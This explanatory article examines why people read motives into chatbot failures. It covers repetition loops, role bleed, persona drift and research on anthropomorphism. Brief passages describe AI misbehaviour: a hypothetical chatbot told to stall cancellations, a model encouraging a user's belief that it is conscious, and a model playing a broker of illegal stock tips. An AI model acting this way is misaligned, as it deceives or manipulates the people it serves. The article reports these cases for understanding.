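# Why people see motives in chatbot malfunctions

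## What an intentional explanation of a malfunction is

An intentional explanation of a malfunction cites what the system wants, believes, feels or is trying to do. Chatbots sometimes fail in odd ways, such as repeating a sentence endlessly, writing the user's next message as well as their own, or changing personality partway through a conversation. Users often explain these failures as they would explain a person's conduct, saying that the chatbot is stubborn, frightened, lying or waking up. This is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics, especially mental states, to something that is not human. A mechanical explanation instead cites how the system works, without reference to goals or beliefs. For most current chatbots, that system is a large language model, a statistical system that learns from very large amounts of text how text continues.

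Suppose a customer asks a phone company's chatbot how to cancel a contract, and the chatbot prints "Let me look into that for you" forty times in a row. The customer concludes that it doesn't want to lose a subscriber and is stalling until they give up. An engineer looking at the same screen says that the sentence happened to come out two or three times, those lines became part of the text the program had to continue, and the most likely next line in a text made up of one repeated line is that line again. Both explanations fit the output, but they lead to different predictions. If the chatbot is stalling, threatening to complain might help. If the engineer is right, a threat should make little difference, and starting a new conversation should fix the problem.

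### How a chatbot produces its replies

The engineer's account relies on a few facts about language models, explained in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026). A model takes a sequence of tokens, units of text that may be a word or part of one, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the sequence. The model runs again on the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the reply ends.

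The input at each step is the conversation so far, which includes the company's instructions, the customer's messages and the chatbot's own earlier words. The weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training, stay fixed during use, so the model learns nothing lasting from an angry customer. Whatever it "remembers" is text that is still in the input, or that the product has stored elsewhere and put back. The screen shows two speakers taking turns in coloured bubbles, but the model receives all the text as a single run of tokens, in which a chat template, a set of hidden markers, separates the user's text from the assistant's.

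After its first training on general text, a model will continue almost any document in almost any voice. The assistant's character comes from a later stage, post-training. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), this stage may include practice on curated conversations, rewards based on human ratings of replies, and training against a written specification of good conduct. The resulting model is good at predicting what a particular character, the Assistant, might say. Lin adds that these procedures alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the character can't be removed to reveal a neutral model underneath. The "me" in "Let me look into that for you" belongs to this character, and the sentence uses the first person whether or not anything in the program is investigating the request.

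### Reasons and causes

People explain one another's behaviour differently depending on whether they think it was done on purpose. The psychologist Bertram Malle (2000) bases *F.EX*, a manual for classifying everyday explanations, on this distinction. A reason explanation cites the beliefs or desires for which an agent acted, as in "Anne watered the plants because she wanted them to grow." A cause explanation cites whatever brought about unintended behaviour, as in "Anne yawned during the lecture because she had not slept enough." To tell the two apart, Malle inserts the words "and that was her reason for choosing to" between the explanation and the behaviour. "She wanted the plants to grow, and that was her reason for choosing to water them" is clumsy but acceptable, but "She had not slept enough, and that was her reason for choosing to yawn" makes little sense.

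The customer's account passes this test because the customer thinks the chatbot chose to repeat the sentence in order to keep a subscriber. The engineer's account fails because the engineer does not think the chatbot noticed thirty identical lines and decided for that reason to add another. Malle classifies an explanation by how the explainer sees the behaviour, so calling the customer's account a reason explanation means only that the customer took the repetition to be deliberate, not that the chatbot had reasons.

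According to Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, people call an action intentional when the agent wanted an outcome, believed that the action would lead to it, intended the action, had the skill to perform it and was aware of doing so. Speakers rarely spell this out, since listeners can infer the rest from one reason. A customer who says "It is stalling" therefore credits the chatbot, perhaps without noticing, with a wish to keep the customer and a belief about what makes customers give up. Across 20 behaviours, ratings of how intentional each one was also predicted whether people explained it with reasons or causes, with a correlation of at least .90 (1 would be perfect). As Thellman and de Graaf point out in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, people explain robots' behaviour in the same way, and they expect causes for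 a robot's accidents and reasons for its deliberate acts.

Cause explanations can also cite mental states. Malle classes "Anne is grinding her teeth because she is nervous" as a cause explanation, and a customer's claim that the chatbot panicked belongs in the same class, because nobody chooses to panic. Malle calls all cause explanations "mechanical" because the cause works without the agent's will. For malfunctions, a narrower sense is more useful, in which an explanation is mechanical only if it cites no feeling, belief or goal. The engineer's account is mechanical in both senses. "It panicked" cites something the chatbot supposedly feels, so it is an intentional explanation, although it is a cause explanation in Malle's scheme.

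"It is stubborn" is harder to classify. If the customer thinks the chatbot repeated itself deliberately, its stubbornness is what Malle calls a causal history of reasons, a background fact that explains how an agent came to have its reasons but isn't one of them. "The company trained it to hold on to customers" can be the same kind of explanation, just as "she was taught to" explains why Anne was polite to her guests. Someone can therefore give a technical-sounding explanation that mentions training and still assume that the chatbot repeated itself on purpose.

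### Three ways to predict a machine

Malle's categories apply to explanations that people give after an event. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how someone might predict a chess computer's moves. One could predict them from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which Dennett calls the physical stance. With the design stance, one works out what the machine is designed to do and assumes that every part works as it should. The intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent. According to *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), one works out what such an agent ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

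Dennett treats the choice among the stances as a practical one. Someone playing against a chess computer does best with the intentional stance, someone redesigning the computer needs the design stance, and someone repairing it needs the physical stance. A player can take the intentional stance without believing that the computer really has beliefs, since the calculation comes out the same whatever one calls them. Dennett mentions an electrician who protected a water pump on the principle that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a worse one.

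Malfunctions are hard to fit into this scheme. In 1971 Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict them, because the other stances assume that the machine works as it should. The later essay gives the example of an alarm clock full of liquid helium, whose behavior we would need physics to predict. But the phone company's computers may have nothing physically wrong with them and may be carrying out every instruction correctly when the forty lines appear. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a set of notes on an early version of that essay, has a more helpful example, an alarm clock that runs slow. Anyone who has noticed how much time it loses can predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it has gears or transistors.

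Dennett also allowed that one can take the design stance at several levels of detail, as the engineer does. Treating the chatbot as a customer-service product leads to the prediction that it will answer questions, which is wrong. But the chatbot is also a model that computes likely continuations of the text so far, and it is still doing this when it malfunctions. An engineer who treats it that way correctly predicts the forty-first line.

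Someone who takes the intentional stance expects the chatbot to know how customers cancel, to want to help, and therefore to answer. Dennett observed that when a prediction about a person fails, people seldom start by giving up the assumption that the person is rational. They first revise what they think the person knows or wants: he must not have heard, or he must not know English. The customer does the same when the chatbot fails to answer, and decides that it never wanted to help. Its forty useless lines then look sensible, but this is only weak evidence for the explanation, because almost any output looks sensible under some goal. Still, an explanation of this type can be correct. The 1979 notes point out that human malfunctions often arise from false beliefs, or from stubbornly pursuing a subgoal at the expense of the main goal. It is also disputed whether the intentional stance suits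 language models at all.

### Heider and Simmel's film

People look for motives even in things that, unlike chatbots, don't use language. The best-known early evidence comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), which used a film about two and a half minutes long. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move in various directions and at various speeds around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

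Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film twice and were asked to write down what happened in it. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 wrote about living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a story that Heider and Simmel thought representative, a man has planned to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, the men fight, and the couple eventually get away. The first man then tries to open his own door and cannot, because he is "so blinded by rage and frustration". The viewer had seen a triangle moving against a rectangle, which she described as a failure and explained by an emotion.

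Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, so motives were to be expected in their answers, but the women also largely agreed on what the motives were. Thirty-five of them used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection, and 34 said that the large triangle broke the house because it was angry at the others' escape. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again wrote about human actions, but their stories varied widely. In one, the large triangle is a man at odds with Fate, and in another it is a prisoner whom the other two have come to kill.

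Heider and Simmel concluded from this that viewers cannot infer a motive from a movement alone. Viewers also use what comes before and after the movement and what the other figures are doing. Most women in the first group said the disc entered the house to hide, but others said it was pushed in. The same should hold for the forty lines. They look like stalling because they followed a request to cancel. If the same lines had followed a question about whether the chatbot is afraid of deletion, they might have looked like fear.

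The experiment's fame tends to hide its limits. (*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a re-test with 32 new films some 75 years later, counted more than 3,000 citations of it.) Heider and Simmel arranged the movements to suggest a plot, and their own list of scenes has the triangles "fight" and the large one "chase" the disc. They showed no film of aimless movement for comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that people very readily see a motive in movement arranged to suggest one, but weak evidence about movement in general. The written stories also don't establish what the viewers believed. Heider and Simmel defended their own "anthropomorphic" words by saying that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated, and some viewers may have used such words for the same reason.

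Psychologists call it mind attribution when someone says or judges that a thing has mental states, whether or not they mean it literally. The usual assumption is that people can attribute mental states to triangles and robots without any view about whether those states are real. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that attribution and belief are so easily separated, and distinguishes several positions a speaker might hold. Someone who says that a robot wants something may think that it really does, may be talking about it as they would a character in a story, or may mean that some non-mental fact about the machine makes the sentence true. The customer who says "it is stalling" could hold any of these positions, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

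### When a malfunction counts as mechanical

Calling the forty lines a mechanical failure means that the best available explanation of them includes no goal or belief of the system. This is a stronger claim than saying the chatbot is a machine, which is equally true when it answers correctly. If computing one token at a time were enough to rule out goals, every chatbot output would count as mechanical, and the word would not distinguish one output from another.

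Lin objects to both this shortcut and the opposite one. Next-token prediction accurately describes the mechanism, but it is a poor guide to everything a finished product can do. Once software turns a model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input, the same prediction can steer a long sequence of behaviour. Lin also holds that current models have no unified, human-like beliefs or intentions, and would reserve words such as "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. A model's fluent, polite, first-person sentences are not evidence of anything beyond such roles.

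So the label has to be a judgement about a single failure, and evidence can overturn it. In the phone company case, the engineer could delete most of the repeated lines from the input and see whether the model then answers the question. The engineer could also ask about opening hours and see whether the loop appears. If it appears with any topic and stops when the repeated lines are gone, those lines explain the loop without any motive to stall. But suppose the chatbot promptly answers every question except those about cancelling, finds a new way to put the customer off each time they rephrase the request, and has hidden instructions from the company to delay such requests. An explanation based on a goal would then predict the next reply better than one based on repeated text, and the engineer would have to change their mind.

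## How repetition, role bleed and persona drift arise

In the phone company case, the engineer proposed deleting the repeated lines to see whether the loop stops. That test draws on years of research into repetition loops, in which a model produces the same word or passage again and again. Users often see two other chatbot failures as deliberate too. In role bleed, a model produces text or speech that belongs to another participant, such as the user. In persona drift, a model gradually departs during a conversation from the character that its training or instructions gave it. All three failures can come from the same token-by-token process that produces good replies.

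### Repetition loops

Suppose the chatbot prints "Let me look into that for you" and then, by chance, prints it again. The input for the next step now contains that line twice in a row. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how such repetition changes the probabilities of the words that follow. In their example, a model first continues "I love" and later continues "I love oranges. I love". "Oranges" is more probable the second time because the same words have already led to it once.

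Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, plus 1,000 strings of random words, and fed each one to a model 100 times in a row. After one repeat, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been at first. The probabilities kept rising with further repeats and then levelled off. Even the random strings showed the effect, but the probabilities rose faster for ordinary sentences, and fastest for those that were most probable to begin with. A stock customer-service phrase is therefore a good candidate for a loop. People rarely repeat sentences this way, and in the Wikipedia text used in the study, only about 0.02% of sentences directly repeat the one before.

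A small increase in the probability of repetition can turn a few copies of a line into a full screen. Suppose that after each copy, the loop continues with a fixed probability p. The chance of at least n more copies is then pⁿ, and the average number of further copies is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). That average is 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. A line that has appeared twice has about a 2% chance of reaching forty copies at p = 0.9 and about a 68% chance at p = 0.99.

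Here p is the probability of repeating the whole line, which the model generates one token at a time. If the line has eight tokens and each follows the loop with probability 0.99, then p is 0.99^8, or about 0.92, and the loop lasts 12 further copies on average. At 0.999 per token, it lasts about 124. Assuming that p stays fixed also underestimates how long the loop lasts. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, instead multiply the separate probabilities of each successive copy. These mostly rise as the copies accumulate, so a loop usually becomes harder to leave the longer it runs.

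### Sampling settings

The model only supplies probabilities, so the text also depends on how the software picks from them. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, write passages of up to 200 tokens under different settings. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. When the software always took the most probable token (greedy decoding), 73.66% of passages were repetitive. When it drew at random from all tokens according to their probabilities, the figure was 0.22%, close to the 0.28% in human text. But the random passages were often incoherent, because an occasional very unlikely word disrupted the text that followed.

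Developers usually choose something in between. One setting is temperature. A low temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be drawn, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. With draws limited to the 40 most probable tokens, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the share of repetitive passages from 0.78% to 8.86%. Holtzman and colleagues proposed another setting, now usually called top-p, which limits draws to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the passages were coherent and only 0.36% were repetitive.

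Chen and Wang found that top-p can turn a very likely continuation of a loop into a certain one. If the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.9 and the threshold is also 0.9, that token fills the group by itself, and the software discards every alternative. They repeated sentences and other short passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven small open models. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, left no alternative to continuing the loop during the last ten copies measured. With no threshold, every passage still left one. This is consistent with the earlier result, since a setting can make loops both less likely to start and harder to leave.

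A model can also keep looping when it still has some chance of leaving the loop. At a temperature of 0.6 and with no threshold, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured text such as tables and lists. It did so in 59 attempts with its developers' recommended settings, and in 24 with a temperature of 1 and no threshold.

Some software discourages repetition by penalising tokens that would extend a repeated passage, but good text repeats itself too. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a popular penalty of this kind, lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. It also cut the success rate on requests to repeat a passage word for word from above 90% to about 10%.

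### What happens inside the model

The usual explanation for the copying is induction heads, which are a type of attention head. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, explains induction heads with the sequence ABCAB. An early head marks C as the token that came just after B. When the model reaches the second B, an induction head uses this mark to locate C and raises the probability that C comes next. The same mechanism lets a model reuse an unusual surname from earlier in a conversation or continue a pattern from a few examples. In a loop, the longer the repeated text, the more matches there are to copy from.

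Other components strengthen the effect. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "repetition neurons". Some, in the middle of the network, respond to a repeating pattern, while others, nearer the output, push the model to copy it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports patterns of internal activity that stay near zero in ordinary replies, then jump and remain high during endless repetition. Adjusting them changed how much the model repeated, so they help to cause the loop. Harmless repetition involved the same patterns, which the researchers hadn't expected, so they decided against training the model to suppress them.

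Loops that look the same can have different causes, so the text alone can't reveal the mechanism behind a loop, let alone a motive. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave small Pythia research models the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% led to repetition. They then gave the models each repeated passage twice, as a pattern to copy, which produced the same output. The models gave the looping tokens high probabilities from the start when the loops arose on their own, but when the models were copying, the probabilities began low and rose quickly. The two kinds of loop also relied partly on different attention heads, although the heads used for copying became active in the spontaneous loops too after a couple of repeats.

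Researchers also disagree about why models repeat themselves. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and in output, and reduced looping by making models ignore some of the repeated words during training. Others trace the repetition to induction heads, the copying circuits that form during training. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the question remains unsettled, partly because experiments that train models from scratch can cover only a few models. The two accounts may well be compatible, since repetition in the training text also affects whether induction heads form.

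### Why reasoning models get stuck

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, brought loops back after ordinary chatbots had become less prone to them. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped on 51% of the harder problems and 13% of the easier ones. Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to errors in learning, because a model that had learned perfectly from QwQ-32B would loop no more often than it does.

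Researchers used a maze-like puzzle to work out one way a model could get stuck repeating itself. At a junction, the training examples take the correct path with probability 0.7 and go back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that has learned this perfectly and always takes the most probable step, which is called greedy decoding, will go forward. But suppose there are five paths and the model can't tell which is correct. It spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14, so going back to the start, still at 0.3, becomes the most probable step. The model goes back, reaches the junction again and goes back again. A small network trained on such puzzles behaved this way. Raising the temperature shortened the loops but didn't teach the network the right path. In a version whose training examples also included some wrong turns, the network's answers at a temperature of 1 were still about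 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion". The name is natural because a person who kept repeating familiar steps whenever a problem got hard would seem to be avoiding the hard part. In the puzzle, though, the term refers only to a comparison between 0.14 and 0.3. The puzzle is also far simpler than real mathematical work, where several causes probably act together.

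Users see only a line that keeps coming back however often they ask for something else, not these numbers. In a person, that repetition would suggest stubbornness, stalling or panic. When the line expresses self-reproach, as in some loops from Google's Gemini, it looks like despair.

### Role bleed

A language model has to use the text and the chat template to work out who is talking, whereas a person in a conversation usually knows. In a common template, the input for a short exchange consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's words (perhaps "How do I cancel?"), a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues with "Go to Settings and choose Cancel contract" and, if all goes well, another closing marker. The software stops the model at that marker, and the user can type again.

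A mistake at the start of the reply can be enough to confuse the roles. Many developers use Hugging Face's software to run open models. The *chat templating* guide in its *Transformers documentation* explains that a marker at the start of the assistant's turn indicates that a reply comes next. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message, for example by extending an unfinished question, instead of replying.

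The more familiar failure happens at the end of the reply. The model may not produce the closing marker, or it may produce one that the software doesn't recognise. Either way, the software keeps running the model to get the next token. In a conversation, an answer is usually followed by another message from the user, so the model writes one, such as "Thanks. Will I get a refund for this month?", and then answers it. Sabr Research's *Fixing EOS Token Errors*, a tutorial for developers, describes a freshly trained model that answers a question perfectly, invents a new question from a nonexistent user, and answers that too. The tutorial attributes this to training examples that lacked the correct closing marker, which left the model without a reliable way to end its turn.

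Ordinary users have also run into role bleed. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt*, someone describes asking a Gemini model questions about a document without supplying the document. The model answered them and then wrote the user's next message, in which "the user" promised to provide the text and then did. Another forum member had seen the same thing and stopped it by regenerating the reply with a lower length limit. A missed marker would explain this, but the post doesn't establish that one was missed.

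To the user, the chatbot seems to be speaking for them. The invented message can be unsettlingly plausible because the model has the user's real messages in its input and can continue their topic, spelling and tone. A person who did this would seem to be interrupting, impersonating the user or even reading their mind. The model can correctly guess what the user was going to ask next without doing any of these, because it has learned to predict likely next questions.

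### The GPT-4o voice case

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, states that in rare instances during testing the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In a recording of one instance that OpenAI published, the chatbot switches partway through an answer from a male voice to a copy of the user's, according to Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature*. All Things How, a technology site, reports that it shouts "NO!" just before the switch. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* reports that noisy input set off the imitation.

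OpenAI's account of the risk doesn't give a step-by-step cause, but the design of the system suggests one. GPT-4o uses a single neural network for text and audio, both input and output. Its input includes a hidden message with a sample of the voice it is supposed to use, followed by the user's speech. The model could therefore continue in either voice, just as a text model could continue as either speaker. If it misidentifies whose turn it is, it may continue in the user's voice. Noise could make this more likely by obscuring where one turn ends and the next begins, although nobody has shown that this is what happened.

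OpenAI added two safeguards. During post-training it used recordings of voice actors as the correct examples, and it allowed the product to use only those voices. It also built a separate classifier, a program that checks the speech as the model produces it. If the speaker doesn't match the chosen voice, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends. In OpenAI's internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4% and 5% of its alarms were false. OpenAI acknowledged that conversations in other languages might end more often than necessary.

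A listener who doesn't know this hears a voice cry "NO!" and then hears their own voice. If a person did that, it would be mockery, or something out of a ghost story. Listeners can also misread the safeguard, because a call that ends abruptly may sound as though the chatbot hung up in anger.

### Persona drift

A chatbot that keeps to its own turn can still stop sounding like itself. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long a model keeps to the instructions it receives at the start. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own hidden instruction, such as to always answer in French or to be very happy. At each point in an eight-round conversation, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score the answer, for instance by checking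 whether it was in French.

Across 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, the copy under test gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other copy's. It had never seen that instruction, only the messages the other copy wrote. But a language model continues the text it is given, so a long run of cheerful messages can lead it to write cheerfully too.

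Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention was moving away from the instruction. In one attention head of a smaller LLaMA2 model, they tracked the share of attention given to the opening instruction across 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the instruction were losing attention simply because the text was growing, the share would be expected to fall steadily. Artificially increasing attention to the instruction helped the model stick to it and damaged its other abilities less than two existing methods did. This supports the idea but doesn't show that lost attention is the whole cause.

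Li and colleagues tested instructions of any kind, while later work looked at character itself. In 2025 a team including Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as flattering the user. It then collects the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, for replies with and without the trait. The persona vector is the average of the activations with the trait minus the average without it. Developers can use the vector to see when the trait is getting stronger, or subtract it from the activations to weaken the trait. They can also use it to detect when further training has accidentally changed a model's character.

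*The Assistant Axis* applied the same idea to the whole character of the Assistant. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for its normal replies. This gave a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which any reply can be placed. Consultants and evaluators are near the Assistant's end, while ghosts, bards and hermits are towards the other.

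They then simulated conversations on four subjects, using three leading models to play the users, with 100 conversations per subject and up to 15 turns in each. When the subject was coding or writing, the models stayed close to the Assistant. In conversations that resembled therapy, and in philosophical ones about AI, all three models moved well away from it. Four types of message went with the largest departures:

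- pressing the model to reflect on itself, for instance by accusing it of "performing" its constraints
- demanding to know what its experience is like
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- confiding something painful

Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model in character.

The researchers concluded that the user's latest message affects where a reply falls on the axis more than the model's earlier position does. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. These measurements don't fit well with the idea of drift as a mood that builds up. Drift can still be gradual, because people's messages become more intense as a conversation goes on, and each message depends partly on the last reply. But a change of subject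 can undo it. In one conversation, Qwen started out playing a broker of illegal stock tips, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the Assistant. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns.

The researchers could also move a model along the axis directly, by adding to its activations. They told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name. Without a push, it gave its real name and identified itself as a language model. Pushed away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose. These replies did not come from long conversations, so a mystical tone alone is poor evidence that a conversation has awakened something.

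The opposite intervention, called activation capping, stops a model's position from falling below its normal range. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% when prompts assigned the model a dangerous role, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability. In another conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious, and Qwen encouraged this, calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen responded more cautiously and didn't encourage the delusion.

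These results come only from fairly small open models, with their reasoning modes switched off or absent, and from simulated users. Leading commercial chatbots may behave differently, but the results match the pattern in public cases, such as the long conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned strange in 2023. Users see a polite assistant become intimate, confessional or grandiose. A person who changed like that would seem to be opening up or revealing a hidden self. But Lin's point about post-training applies here too, because there is no neutral model underneath the Assistant to reveal. Before post-training, pushing Gemma and Llama along the same axis already produced more helpful professionals and fewer spiritual figures. The Assistant seems to draw largely on characters already in the training text, and the characters that appear when it drifts probably do too.

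### Changes that look like drift

A chatbot's personality can also change independently of the conversation, when the company releases a new version of the model, with different weights, or rewrites its hidden instructions. A user who returns the next day may find the chatbot curt or oddly cheerful and conclude that it is angry with them. Persona drift happens while the weights stay the same, and it should disappear in a new conversation. A new version sounds different to everyone who uses it, starting with its first reply, and opening a new conversation doesn't bring the old manner back.

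Some products also route messages to different models, for example by sending simple questions to a cheaper one. The tone can then change between replies even though the name on the screen stays the same. A switch like this is harder to tell from drift, because the message that triggers it might also move a single model out of character. Unless the product shows which model wrote each reply, the user may have no way to know which happened.

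When a chatbot loses its memory of earlier messages, it looks more as if it has turned cold than as if it has changed personality. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and when a conversation exceeds that limit, the software may cut or summarise the oldest part. The user's name, a running joke or an agreed role can be lost as a result. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the instruction was still in the input when the model stopped following it. A user can often check for lost memory by asking about a detail from early in the conversation. If the chatbot can't supply it, but behaves as before once the user pastes the early messages back in, the missing text caused the change.

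## Unpredictable behaviour and the need for control

When a phone company's chatbot prints the same line forty times, the customer didn't expect it and can't stop it. According to a well-known theory in psychology, people are more inclined to see a mind in a machine under these conditions. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed the theory to explain why anthropomorphism varies so much between people, things and situations. The theory has three factors, of which one concerns what people know and two concern what they want.

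The first factor is how readily a thing brings knowledge about humans to mind, and how well that knowledge seems to apply. People know more about themselves than about almost anything else, so they tend to reason about unfamiliar things from their own case. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of young children, who understand people before they understand much about animals and anthropomorphize animals freely until they learn more. Knowledge about humans is also easier to apply to a thing that looks or moves like a person.

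The second factor is the wish for company, which people who lack contact with others may look for in pets, gadgets or gods. In studies that Waytz and colleagues review, chronically lonely people were more likely than others to anthropomorphize their pets and gadgets, and people described their pets as more humanlike after an experiment made them feel lonely.

The third is effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by Waytz, traces the term to the psychologist Robert White's use of it in 1959. People know a lot about why other people act as they do. Applying that knowledge to a puzzling machine gives them an explanation of its behaviour, an expectation of what it will do next and some idea of how to influence it. The theory therefore predicts more anthropomorphism when a thing is hard to predict,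 or when someone has more to gain from predicting it.

A malfunction acts mainly on this third factor. When the phone company's chatbot wrote "Let me look into that for you" a second time, the customer no longer knew what it was doing or how to get an answer from it. The other two factors stayed the same. The chatbot had already been writing fluent sentences in the first person, which made knowledge about humans easy to apply, and the customer was no lonelier than before. Some malfunctions affect the other factors too. A chatbot that starts saying it is lonely sounds more like a person than it did before, and may appeal to a user who wants company.

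Effectance motivation doesn't always lead to anthropomorphism. Waytz and colleagues note that if a thing brings to mind another concept that fits it better, people may use that concept to make sense of it instead. The engineer wants to understand the forty lines at least as much as the customer does. But the engineer knows about tokens and repetition loops, and can satisfy that desire with a mechanical explanation.

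### Computers and gadgets

Waytz and colleagues ran six studies to test the third factor, beginning with ordinary computer trouble. In an earlier survey they cite, 79% of respondents scolded their computers for failing to do what they wanted, and 73% cursed them.

In Study 1, 49 students marked one line to show how much their computer appeared to "have a mind of its own" and another to show how often they had problems with it or its software. The two answers had a correlation of .52. Another 63 students rated whether their computer appeared to behave as if it had beliefs and desires, and here the correlation with problems was .34. Squaring these correlations shows that the two answers shared about 27% of their variation in the first group and 12% in the second.

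These correlations don't show that malfunctions caused the students to see minds in their computers. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that students with troublesome computers may have owned them for longer or known less about them. Malfunctions are also unpleasant, and bad outcomes may themselves prompt people to look for an agent. Or students who already thought of their computers as wilful may have remembered more malfunctions.

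Study 2 was an experiment in which 32 people read about 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In one description, the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they press snooze. In the other, Clocky does one of the two, but the owner can't choose which. Each participant read 15 descriptions of the first type and 15 of the second. The researchers swapped the descriptions for half of the participants, so differences between the gadgets can't explain the result.

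Participants rated whether each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, with instructions to take the questions literally. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference is statistically reliable but small, about a third of a standard deviation. Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they were not simply rating these gadgets higher on everything or attributing minds to the gadgets they liked.

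The experiment doesn't separate unpredictability from lack of control, because owners who can program Clocky can both predict and control it, and other owners can do neither. To check that the descriptions had worked, the researchers asked how well people could control each gadget, and the answers averaged 5.11 for the predictable gadgets and 2.85 for the unpredictable ones. They didn't ask how predictable the gadgets seemed. An earlier experiment by Barrett and Johnson, which Waytz and colleagues describe, suggests that control may matter on its own. When describing a set of moving marbles, people who had no control over them used more words that imply intention than people who did. But the experiment only counted these words, so the people without control may have used more of them just because they said more.

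### Do people think of humans as unpredictable?

The result of Study 2 might not depend on motivation. If people think of humans as unpredictable, an unpredictable gadget could remind them of a human whether or not they want to understand it. Waytz and colleagues checked this by asking another 39 people from the same university two questions. The first was whether predictable or unpredictable movement (either of two movements occurring at random) is more typical of a human. Twenty-four people, or 62%, chose predictable movement.

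The second question, which was closer to the experiment, asked which kind of behaviour in a technological device would remind them most of a human. Seventeen chose unpredictable behaviour, 15 chose predictable behaviour and 7 chose neither, which is too even a split to show a general association. Still, the 17 who chose unpredictable behaviour made up 44% of the group. If the people in Study 2 were similar, many of them may have made the same connection, which could explain part of the small difference of 0.33 points. The check makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

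### The brain imaging study

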